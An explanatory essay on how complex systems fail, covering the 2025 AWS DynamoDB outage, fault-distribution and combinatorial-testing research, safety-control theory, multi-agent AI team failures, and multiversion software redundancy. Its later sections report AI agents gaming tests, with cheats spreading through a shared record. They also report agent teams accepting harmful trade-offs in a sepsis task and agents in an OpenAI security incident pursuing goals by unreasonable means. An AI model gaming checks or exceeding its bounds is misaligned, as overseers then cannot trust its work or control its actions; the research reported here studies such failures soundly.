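Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure in its Northern Virginia region disrupted many services and, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, crippled the messaging app Signal for hours. AWS's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* is detailed enough to show how the failure spread from part to part.

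It began in the automation that manages network names for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in DNS, the internet's directory, and gets back the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. A component called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing those addresses. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, apply the plans. The copies run independently in separate groups of data centres so that the work continues if one copy fails.

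The failure happened as follows:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the last one applied, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Another Enactor took one of the newest and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The fast Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, so nothing stopped it.
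5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in use. DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address.

From 11:48 pm Pacific time, no program could open a new connection to DynamoDB through that name. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the error. Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the DNS records by 2:25 am. Customers could connect again by 2:40 am.

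Most of the disruption came afterwards, and AWS did not declare the event over until 2:20 pm. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, keeps track of its physical machines through short leases that a manager program must keep renewing. Renewal depends on the DynamoDB database, so by the time the database recovered, leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. The manager then tried to renew them across the whole fleet, but there were so many that renewals timed out before it could finish them, and each one that timed out went back into the queue.

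This is congestive collapse, and it does not end by itself. Suppose a manager can process 1,000 renewals a minute and each request expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 5,000 in time. With 50,000 in the queue, most requests expire before their turn and rejoin it, and the manager can spend all its time on useless work. AWS had no established procedure for this. After several attempts, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 am and began restarting the managers, which emptied their queues. All leases were back by 5:28 am.

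New servers could now start, but the system that connects them to the network also had a backlog. Load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, began sending traffic to new machines before their network settings had arrived. Health checks on these machines alternately failed and passed, so the automation kept removing and restoring capacity. This extra activity slowed the health checks and triggered more removals, including some of healthy capacity. At 9:36 am, engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped.

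The AWS outage has a counterpart to each of the four premises. AWS describes the collision between the Enactors as unlikely, nobody had foreseen it, it was harmful, and it cut off the database at once. But the fact that nobody had foreseen it doesn't show that it was unforeseeable. Programmers know this type of fault well: a program checks a condition, and the condition changes before the program acts on it. A second check at the moment of writing would have rejected the old plan. AWS is also now building tests for the lease manager's recovery, so at least some of what went wrong there could have been tested for.

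The damage spread closely along the dependencies between systems. Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, because they didn't need a valid lease to keep working. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. But some customers of the data warehouse Redshift could not log in anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because a defect made the software look up their user groups in Northern Virginia.

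### Whether more complex code has more faults

The main objection to the premise that interactions grow faster than the number of parts is that the formula for pairs gives only an upper limit. Designers decide which parts can affect one another. If they divide 100 parts into 10 groups of 10 and let only one part in each group communicate with other groups, there are 450 possible pairs inside the groups and 45 between them, for a total of 495 instead of 4,950. This reduction holds only if the groups have no hidden connections, such as a shared database.

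In two large telecoms products, faults were heavily concentrated in some modules, but module size did little to explain which ones. If interactions inside a module caused most of its faults, and grew with the square of its size, larger modules should have more faults per line. Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson tested related beliefs on two releases of a telephone-switching system. They found that the worst fifth of the modules contained 60% of the faults that testers found before release, but only 30% of the code. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013) repeated the study on five releases of another product in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*. There, the worst fifth contained 63% to 80% of the pre-release faults and 23% to 32% of the code.

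The correlation between a module's size and its number of faults ranged from 0.06 to 0.37 over the five releases. Larger modules had slightly fewer faults per line before release. Dividing by size automatically produces some of that effect, but there is no sign that faults rise steeply with size. These figures are weaker evidence about interactions between modules, because a fault counts against the module where programmers fix it. Such a record would probably list the collision between the Enactors as one fault in one component.

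Measures of complexity that go beyond code size have a poor record. The most popular is Thomas McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decision points in the code plus one. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) found about one decision for every four executable lines in a mature software library and concluded that the two counts are almost interchangeable. Khaled El Emam and colleagues studied measures for object-oriented programs, and Never Work in Theory's *The confounding effect of class size on the validity of object-oriented metrics* (2011) reports that code size accounted for all the significant variation in their results.

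However, *Revisiting the Debate* (Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tracked changes to about 730,000 Java methods, which are small named blocks of code, in 47 projects. Complexity measures helped to predict which methods programmers would later change, even after the researchers statistically removed the effect of size. The strength of the effect depended on method length and on how the researchers measured change. Predicting changes is also different from predicting failures, since programmers often change code to add features.

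Many of the older studies have a similar weakness, because they judged a measure by how well it matched the faults found before release. In Fenton and Ohlsson's data, modules with no faults after release had accounted for 93% of the earlier faults in one release and 77% in the other. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, suggest that testers may have examined those modules more thoroughly, so that a high count would reflect good testing rather than bad code. Galinac Grbac and colleagues found the opposite, with such modules accounting for only 2% to 26% of the earlier faults. However, they had no data from normal operation and counted faults from tests at customers' sites instead. Neither study recorded how much effort went into testing each module. In Lui Sha's model of reliability, that effort is no less important than complexity.

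Counts of connections do somewhat better than counts of decisions. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* reports that Fenton and Ohlsson's data did not support cyclomatic complexity as an improvement on size, but weakly supported measures based on the signals that modules send one another. In *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar in programs built around language models. They compared 52 measures across 118 components with three signs of difficult maintenance: repeated bug fixes, the number of months with changes, and the number of contributors.

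| What the measure counts | Correlation before allowing for size | After allowing for size |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points in code (cyclomatic complexity) | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Methods that a component can call | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Share of prompt instructions with a condition | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Places where the code calls a language model | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Memory stores that a component manages | 0.50 | 0.40 |

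Only ten of the 52 measures remained significant on all three signs after the researchers allowed for size. The two strongest, memory stores and model calls, also held up on 20 components from projects outside the original sample. Even so, a correlation of 0.40 explains only about a sixth of the remaining variation. Components at the centre of a popular project also attract more contributors and more fixes, whatever their quality. The results give developers some reason to review a component with many memory stores more carefully, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

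### How many conditions a failure needs

Perrow's second premise, that nobody can test all the interactions, is true. A device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values has 10²⁰ possible input combinations. How much this matters depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure, and researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have collected evidence that the number is usually small.

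*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings would have caught 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw took four conditions to trigger. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure took more than six. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, NIST researchers have since found the same limit of six in thousands of failure reports.

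If no failure needs more than four particular settings, testers only have to cover every combination of four settings. The 20-input device has 4,845 groups of four inputs, each with 10,000 combinations of values, or about 48 million combinations. But every test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 of these combinations, one from each group. At least 10,000 tests are therefore needed, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice. Covering every combination of six settings would take at least a million. A computer can run that many tests, but it can't run the 10²⁰ needed to cover every combination of all 20 inputs.

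This is a strong reply for software with a modest number of well-defined settings, but the evidence is biased because investigators can count the conditions only for failures that somebody has noticed and understood. Of the 342 medical recalls, 233 did not contain enough detail for this count. Failures that need many conditions are also rare. If each input variable takes its 10 values equally often and independently, a fault that needs particular values of six variables appears on average once in a million inputs, and one that needs ten appears once in 10 billion. The second fault may never appear in a small product but could appear regularly in a large cloud service. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that there is no guarantee of finding every defect.

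Kuhn and colleagues also caution that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, as the AWS outage shows. A slow Enactor, a fast one, and a clean-up at the wrong moment were enough to cause it. That so few conditions were needed agrees with the NIST finding, but these conditions concern timing and do not appear on any list of settings. Interfaces between parts were a weak point even in an early autonomous system, the software that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Tests of every pair of values found over 80% of two classes of planning bugs, but only about half of the bugs in the interfaces and in the engine.

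An AI agent's main input is text. A tester can usefully list the currencies, refund limits and account types and cover their combinations, but cannot list every message a customer might write. A tester who sorts those messages into ten types has to assume that the agent treats all messages of the same type alike.

A simple trigger can also have complex consequences. On the US Navy ship *Yorktown*, a zero in one database field made a program divide by zero, which crashed the local network and disabled the ship. Better testing of single inputs might have found the fault, but containing it would have required looser coupling between the ship's systems.

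### Control in place of foresight

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagrees that harmful interactions make accidents inevitable. She argues that accidents happen because a system lacks adequate control over its own behaviour, and that complexity matters only because it makes control harder. Engineers do not have to foresee every interaction, just as a shipbuilder, in an example from Dulac and colleagues, can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. In the approach that *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes, engineers define the losses they want to prevent and identify the hazardous states that precede them. They then either redesign the system so that it cannot enter those states or add controls that return it to a normal one.

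The AWS case supports this. An engineer who had never imagined the Enactors colliding could still have written a rule that the clean-up must never delete the plan in use. That rule would have kept DynamoDB's DNS record from becoming empty, whatever the cause. AWS has promised to add protections against incorrect plans, among other changes.

Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow gave up too early because he considered only one remedy, redundancy, which adds parts. Engineers can instead remove a hazard, separate parts, or simplify the design. For example, plugs that fit only the right socket prevent wiring mistakes and make an assembly simpler to use.

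This approach still requires somebody to know which states are hazardous, and the controls must recognise them correctly. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was programmed to shut down its engines on landing. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a signal that the software interpreted as contact with the ground, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both worked as designed. During the AWS outage, customers could not open support cases for a similar reason. The support site was designed to bypass a system for account data if that system gave no valid reply. Instead, the system returned wrong replies that looked usable, and the site locked out legitimate users.

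In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (Surfing Complexity, 2017), Lorin Hochstein proposes that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour in a subsystem whose main purpose is reliability. He gives three examples from AWS. In 2012, a program that monitored the health of storage servers leaked memory. In 2015, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service under a protocol that was presumably there to tolerate faults. In 2017, the S3 storage service went down while an engineer was investigating a slow billing system. The 2025 outage also fits, since it involved both the redundant Enactors and the automatic health checks.

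Four outages at one company, three of them chosen by the author of the conjecture, do not establish a majority. The claim could also be true even if safeguards prevent far more outages than they cause. Suppose a system would have 100 major outages without a certain safeguard, which prevents 99 of them and causes one new one. The safeguard was involved in half of the two remaining outages, yet it reduced the total by 98%. To judge a safeguard, an engineer needs to know how many failures it prevented, which incident reports rarely include.

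The conjecture is more useful as advice on where to look for faults. Safeguards can usually remove machines or redirect traffic across a whole system, and because they often run only in emergencies, their faults can go unnoticed for years. Hochstein expects the same problem with AI agents that respond to outages. In this forecast, the agents will resolve many incidents, but one day they will fail to diagnose a problem, make it worse with repeated attempts to fix it, and leave engineers to work out what both the system and the agents have done. The main support for it is a security incident in which agents at OpenAI pursued their goals by means that no human colleague would have considered reasonable.

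### Time to step in

Research on "high-reliability organisations" challenges the premise that tight coupling leaves no time to act. Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts and others studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. They argued that these organisations run complex, tightly coupled operations with very few accidents, and credited shared safety goals, constant training, backup staff and equipment, and giving authority to people close to the work. For example, even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can call off a landing.

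Dulac and colleagues, critics of this research, reply that the organisations are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how one sector can affect another, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. The researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work, which is the opposite of interactive complexity. Carrier landings also have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities.

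This reply risks making Perrow's theory impossible to refute. If critics can reclassify every safe system as loosely coupled, no safe system can count as evidence against the theory. Neither complexity nor coupling has an agreed scale for classifying systems in advance. But for air traffic control, the reply rests on specific features that anyone could have observed beforehand, such as the distance between aircraft. The case therefore supports a more modest version of the theory, in which accidents depend on coupling and designers can reduce that coupling.

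The right to call off a landing also works because it only allows a change towards the safer outcome, and the sailor needs little knowledge of the rest of the ship to use it. Dulac and colleagues warn that in a tightly coupled system, people who act alone on a local view can cause accidents, because their decisions may clash with decisions made elsewhere. Something similar happened when the load balancers' health checks removed healthy capacity, and teams of AI agents can fail to coordinate in similar ways.

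Looser coupling has drawbacks. Wider spacing between aircraft means fewer landings per hour, and an overnight queue makes the customer with the broken lamp wait until morning for the money. AWS plans to limit how much capacity any one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which will protect healthy machines from a false alarm but may keep some broken ones in service for longer.

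## Failures in teams of AI agents

AI agents that share a job each act on partial information, much as the load balancers did in the AWS outage. In a typical team, a coordinator agent divides the work among the others. The agents often run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions, tools and context, which is the text the model receives when it chooses an action.

### Why designers split the work

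Giving each agent its own context keeps out text that is irrelevant to its task. In the refund shop, a fraud agent can read hundreds of old orders without filling the refund agent's context. Separate roles allow narrower permissions, so the fraud agent can read payment records but not send money. Several agents can also work in parallel, and one can review another's work, although a reviewer that runs on the same model may miss the same errors.

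Splitting work between agents also means that they have to pass information to each other. If the customer with the broken lamp mentions having moved house, but the refund agent tells the fraud agent only that two addresses don't match, the fraud agent may block an honest claim. The agents have to share assumptions, such as whether an amount of 4000 is in dollars or cents. They also need a rule for when the work is finished. If the refund agent waits for the fraud agent to clear a claim, but the fraud agent reports only problems, an honest customer never gets the money.

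### What goes wrong in practice

The most detailed catalogue of such failures comes from the University of California, Berkeley. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces, or complete records of runs, from seven open-source frameworks. Two of these, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate software companies whose staff are all agents. Six experts read 150 of the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into a taxonomy called MAST, with 14 types in three categories. A language model, whose labels matched the experts' fairly well on a test sample, then labelled the whole collection.

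| Category | Share of labelled failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | A user asked ChatDev for a word game without a fixed word list, and it wrote one with a fixed list |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | An agent knew what form of username a login required but did not tell its supervisor, whose logins kept failing |
| Checking the result | 24% | ChatDev's reviewers passed a chess program that compiled, but they had not checked it against the rules of chess |

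A single agent can also fail in many of these ways, including the three most common: repeating steps that are already complete (15.7%), acting against its own stated reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%). Withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input together make up less than 3%. The study shows how teams fail, but it has no matched group of single agents, so it does not show how many of the failures come from splitting the work.

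Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev, which had completed 8 of 32 programming tasks. The agent that played the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before covering all the requirements, so they rewrote the instructions to let only the senior agent in a conversation end it, and told reviewers to look for problems specific to the task. ChatDev then completed 11 tasks. The second repair sent work back for revision until the agent that played the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review, up to a maximum number of rounds. That raised the total to 13. With so few tasks, some of the gain may be luck, and ChatDev still failed most of them. The researchers themselves do not consider the improvements substantial.

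### When more agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the comparison with single agents that the Berkeley study lacks. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Prompts and tools stayed the same, and teams had the same computing budget as single agents. The five structures were:

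- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work alone, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator assigns the work, checks the results and combines them.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the agents, which can also talk among themselves.

The table shows how the best and worst team structures changed the success rate relative to a single agent.

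| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
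| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis divides naturally among agents: one can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator needs only their conclusions. But in the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and used much of its budget on messages about them.

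The study's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures come from an analysis of the traces and estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how much more often teams fail. For failed tasks, the paper gives an increase of only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. On average, independent agents failed 63% of tasks, centralised teams 54% and single agents 53%. The amplification figure did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues allowed for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

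A coordinator catches some mistakes. Centralised teams left out needed information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. Teams with more channels between agents also had more coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The rate was 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrids, which have the channels of both.

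The paper's rule of thumb is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule held for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with one of the two software benchmarks, but not for the office tasks, where a decentralised team improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical effect behind the threshold also weakens when the analysis accounts for the small number of benchmarks, which is six.

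Equal budgets make the comparison fair but put teams at a disadvantage, because in practice people often add agents in order to use more computing power. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266, while agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21. The group used about four times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and about half of the flaws it found were outside the assigned parts. Within those parts, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. They had only 12 flaws in common, which is a good reason to use both.

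This search suits a team because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil the other agents' work. Mathematics can also suit a team. A large number of agents working together produced OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. But even a suitable task has a most efficient team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in its web-development tasks, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

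### Safety as nobody's job

A team of AI agents can finish every assigned part and still produce something that no member would have accepted alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and the other patients cost $500 each, so the average was at least $1,445.

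The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two. Catching fewer cases also made treatment cheaper, so the teams had made a different trade-off rather than simply written worse code. A single agent with the same model usually avoided that trade-off.

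The researchers propose diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, a term from studies of why bystanders are less likely to help when others are present. Each coder had one module, and users usually want a coder to stay within its module. But teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real patient records, less likely to discover that it missed sepsis cases, and less likely to fix the problem when they did. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

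This calculation is suggestive but not conclusive. A language model labelled the behaviours and had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label. In another task, which required a news recommender to balance readership against misinformation, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The remedies provide more direct evidence because the researchers changed who was responsible and measured the effect. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with the power to edit any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, the gain was 32 points. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, nor did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems.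 The specification alone raised the score by 15 points, but those teams did not test more often. It seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own modules.

### How one cheat becomes many

Agents that read each other's work can also copy its faults. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered the designs and predictions. About four fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

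Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did when they saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in a shared record. A team can therefore cheat far more than the rate for single agents suggests. If ten agents each have a 7% chance of cheating, there is about an even chance that at least one will (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). If an automatic check accepts that cheat and the other agents then read the record, nearly all of them may cheat too.

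Labeling a cheat as accepted appears to work as permission. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat, even though they had no example to copy. But a cheat in the record also shows other agents a method that works, even if it was rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. Warnings worked best before a cheat was accepted. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, compared with 82% when it was already labeled as accepted.

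Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. All of this cheating happened on one of the two programming problems, and all 3,055 agents working on the other followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest work could never pass every test, so these rates are a poor guide to how often cheating would spread in ordinary projects. But the experiments show that it can spread quickly among agents that seldom cheat alone.

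### One agent for everyone or one each

Agents that act for different people may not share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) introduced 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. It compared one coordinator that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent, and the coordinator did better in all four settings.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a token budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could exchange messages and 7% for a team whose agents could not. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with an OpenAI model.

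More communication did not always help. In a fully booked clinic, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook anyone they displaced. Opus 5 teams succeeded more often without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%), perhaps because shared patient notes already contained most of what the agents needed.

When groups ordered food or booked trips, a message could arrive too late. The coordinator followed one user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94% of completed team orders, the request had been sent to the ordering agent before it placed the order, but it had entered that agent's context by then in only 47% to 67%. Similarly, the slow Enactor at AWS acted on a check that was already out of date.

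A check at the moment of action helped here too. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed food orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these orders then honoured the request, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference (47%), although adding a lead had improved the teams with a shared token budget at every size. Those teams had needed someone to set priorities, but the food orders failed because the agent placing them had not seen a message.

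Clear procedures helped most in the clinic. The researchers told agents to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on what other callers told them, and to make the booking before the call ended. With these instructions, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. This shows that the team's earlier low score was not a limit of the model. It does not show that a team is the better design for a clinic, because the coordinator did not get the same instructions.

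### What a stronger model removes

Some of these failures may be due to old models. Most of the runs in the Berkeley collection used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or older and smaller models. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many teams depend on elaborate prompts and predicts that this will change as companies train models for teamwork.

An appendix to the Berkeley study helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of how the agents are organised. The researchers ran ChatDev and MetaGPT 100 times each with two open models, the small CodeLlama-7B and the much stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The table gives the number of runs with each failure.

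| Failure | ChatDev, weaker model | ChatDev, stronger model | MetaGPT, weaker model | MetaGPT, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted the conversation for no reason | 50 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Drifted away from the task | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
| Did not recognise that the task was finished | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Stopped too early | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |

The stronger model almost eliminated restarts and greatly reduced drifting in both frameworks, but it did not solve the problem of when to stop. ChatDev nearly always carried on too long, while MetaGPT stopped too early in almost half of its runs. Both used the same model, so the difference must come from how the two frameworks organise the work.

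With newer models too, success depends on both the model and how information is divided among the agents. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one member pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time with any of the models. A better model therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost by dividing the facts, but putting them all in one context would have avoided that loss.

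Skill at one kind of teamwork also does not guarantee skill at another. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, two older models left much of their code unmerged because their changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because their agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged their work, yet its teams achieved just 12% of the best possible value in the shared-budget test. Similarly, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task but the smallest, 3 points, on the news task.

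Cheating depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, so a team of such agents might not need protection against this fault. Late messages can affect any model, because no model can use information that its harness has not yet delivered. A designer can estimate how much the team's organisation itself hurts performance by giving the same task to one agent with all the information, as several of these studies did. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work, and reports that developers sometimes choose a more elaborate one because it sounds sophisticated.

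## Redundancy and failures with a common cause

Agents can also duplicate work instead of dividing it. A shop could have three agents calculate each refund and pay whatever amount at least two of them agree on. Engineers have long used this redundancy in hardware, where parts tend to wear out at different times. But a second copy of a program contains the same design faults as the first. In the AWS outage, all three copies of the Enactor had the same flawed check. Redundant software therefore needs different versions of the program, and its value depends on whether those versions fail on different inputs.

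### What voting promises

Suppose three versions of a program each fail on one task in 1,000, and the system uses the majority's answer. The majority fails only if at least two versions fail on the same task. There are three possible pairs, so if failures are independent, the probability of this is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or three in a million. Voting then cuts the failure rate by a factor of more than 300 compared with a single version.

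Suppose that a tenth of each version's failures have a cause that all three share, such as the same wrong assumption about currencies. Engineers call these common-cause failures. All three versions then fail together once in 10,000 tasks, and their remaining failures make the majority fail on only about two more tasks in a million. In total, the majority fails about 34 times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

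Adding more versions would hardly help. With five, the system fails only if at least three fail at once, which independent failures would almost never cause, but the shared cause would still make it fail once in 10,000 tasks. Even if only 1% of failures were shared, a three-version system would fail about four times as often as if all failures were independent.

### Why separate work is not enough

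Having people write the versions without any contact does not make the versions' failures independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, assuming only that some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write for a specification that would fail on input x. A high θ(x) means that x is hard. The average of θ over the operational profile, written E[θ], is the failure rate of an average program. If someone picks two programs at random, then:

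1. On a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x). The two choices are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Over all inputs, both fail with probability E[θ²], the average of θ(x)².
3. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Therefore E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the result of the product rule. The second is the excess from hard inputs, which is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard.

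This excess can be large. Suppose that every version handles 99% of a shop's orders correctly, and that each of the remaining orders causes one version in ten to fail. The average version then fails on one order in 1,000. Two versions fail together on one order in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate given by the product rule, and a majority vote among three versions reduces failures by only 72%. As with MAKER's votes, extra versions help only on inputs that most versions get right.

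In practice, nobody knows θ. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual because it depends on a variance that is difficult to estimate. The result also describes an average pair of programs, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. Even so, the result shows that failure rates can't be multiplied together without evidence that the versions fail independently.

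Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed with different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the excess becomes their covariance, Cov(θ₁, θ₂). If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, a version developed with one method might fail only on orders with mixed currencies, and a version developed with the other only on orders with split deliveries. If no order has both, the two versions never fail together. This is a reason to require different methods instead of just separate teams, but the theory provides no way to determine which methods would have a negative covariance.

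### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The classic test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to check radar points against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

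Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Others handled only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused them.

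Voting still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that an average program failed on 702 inputs in a million, while an average vote of three programs failed on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. The actual failure rate was about 34 times as high, roughly the same ratio as in the example in which versions share a tenth of their failures.

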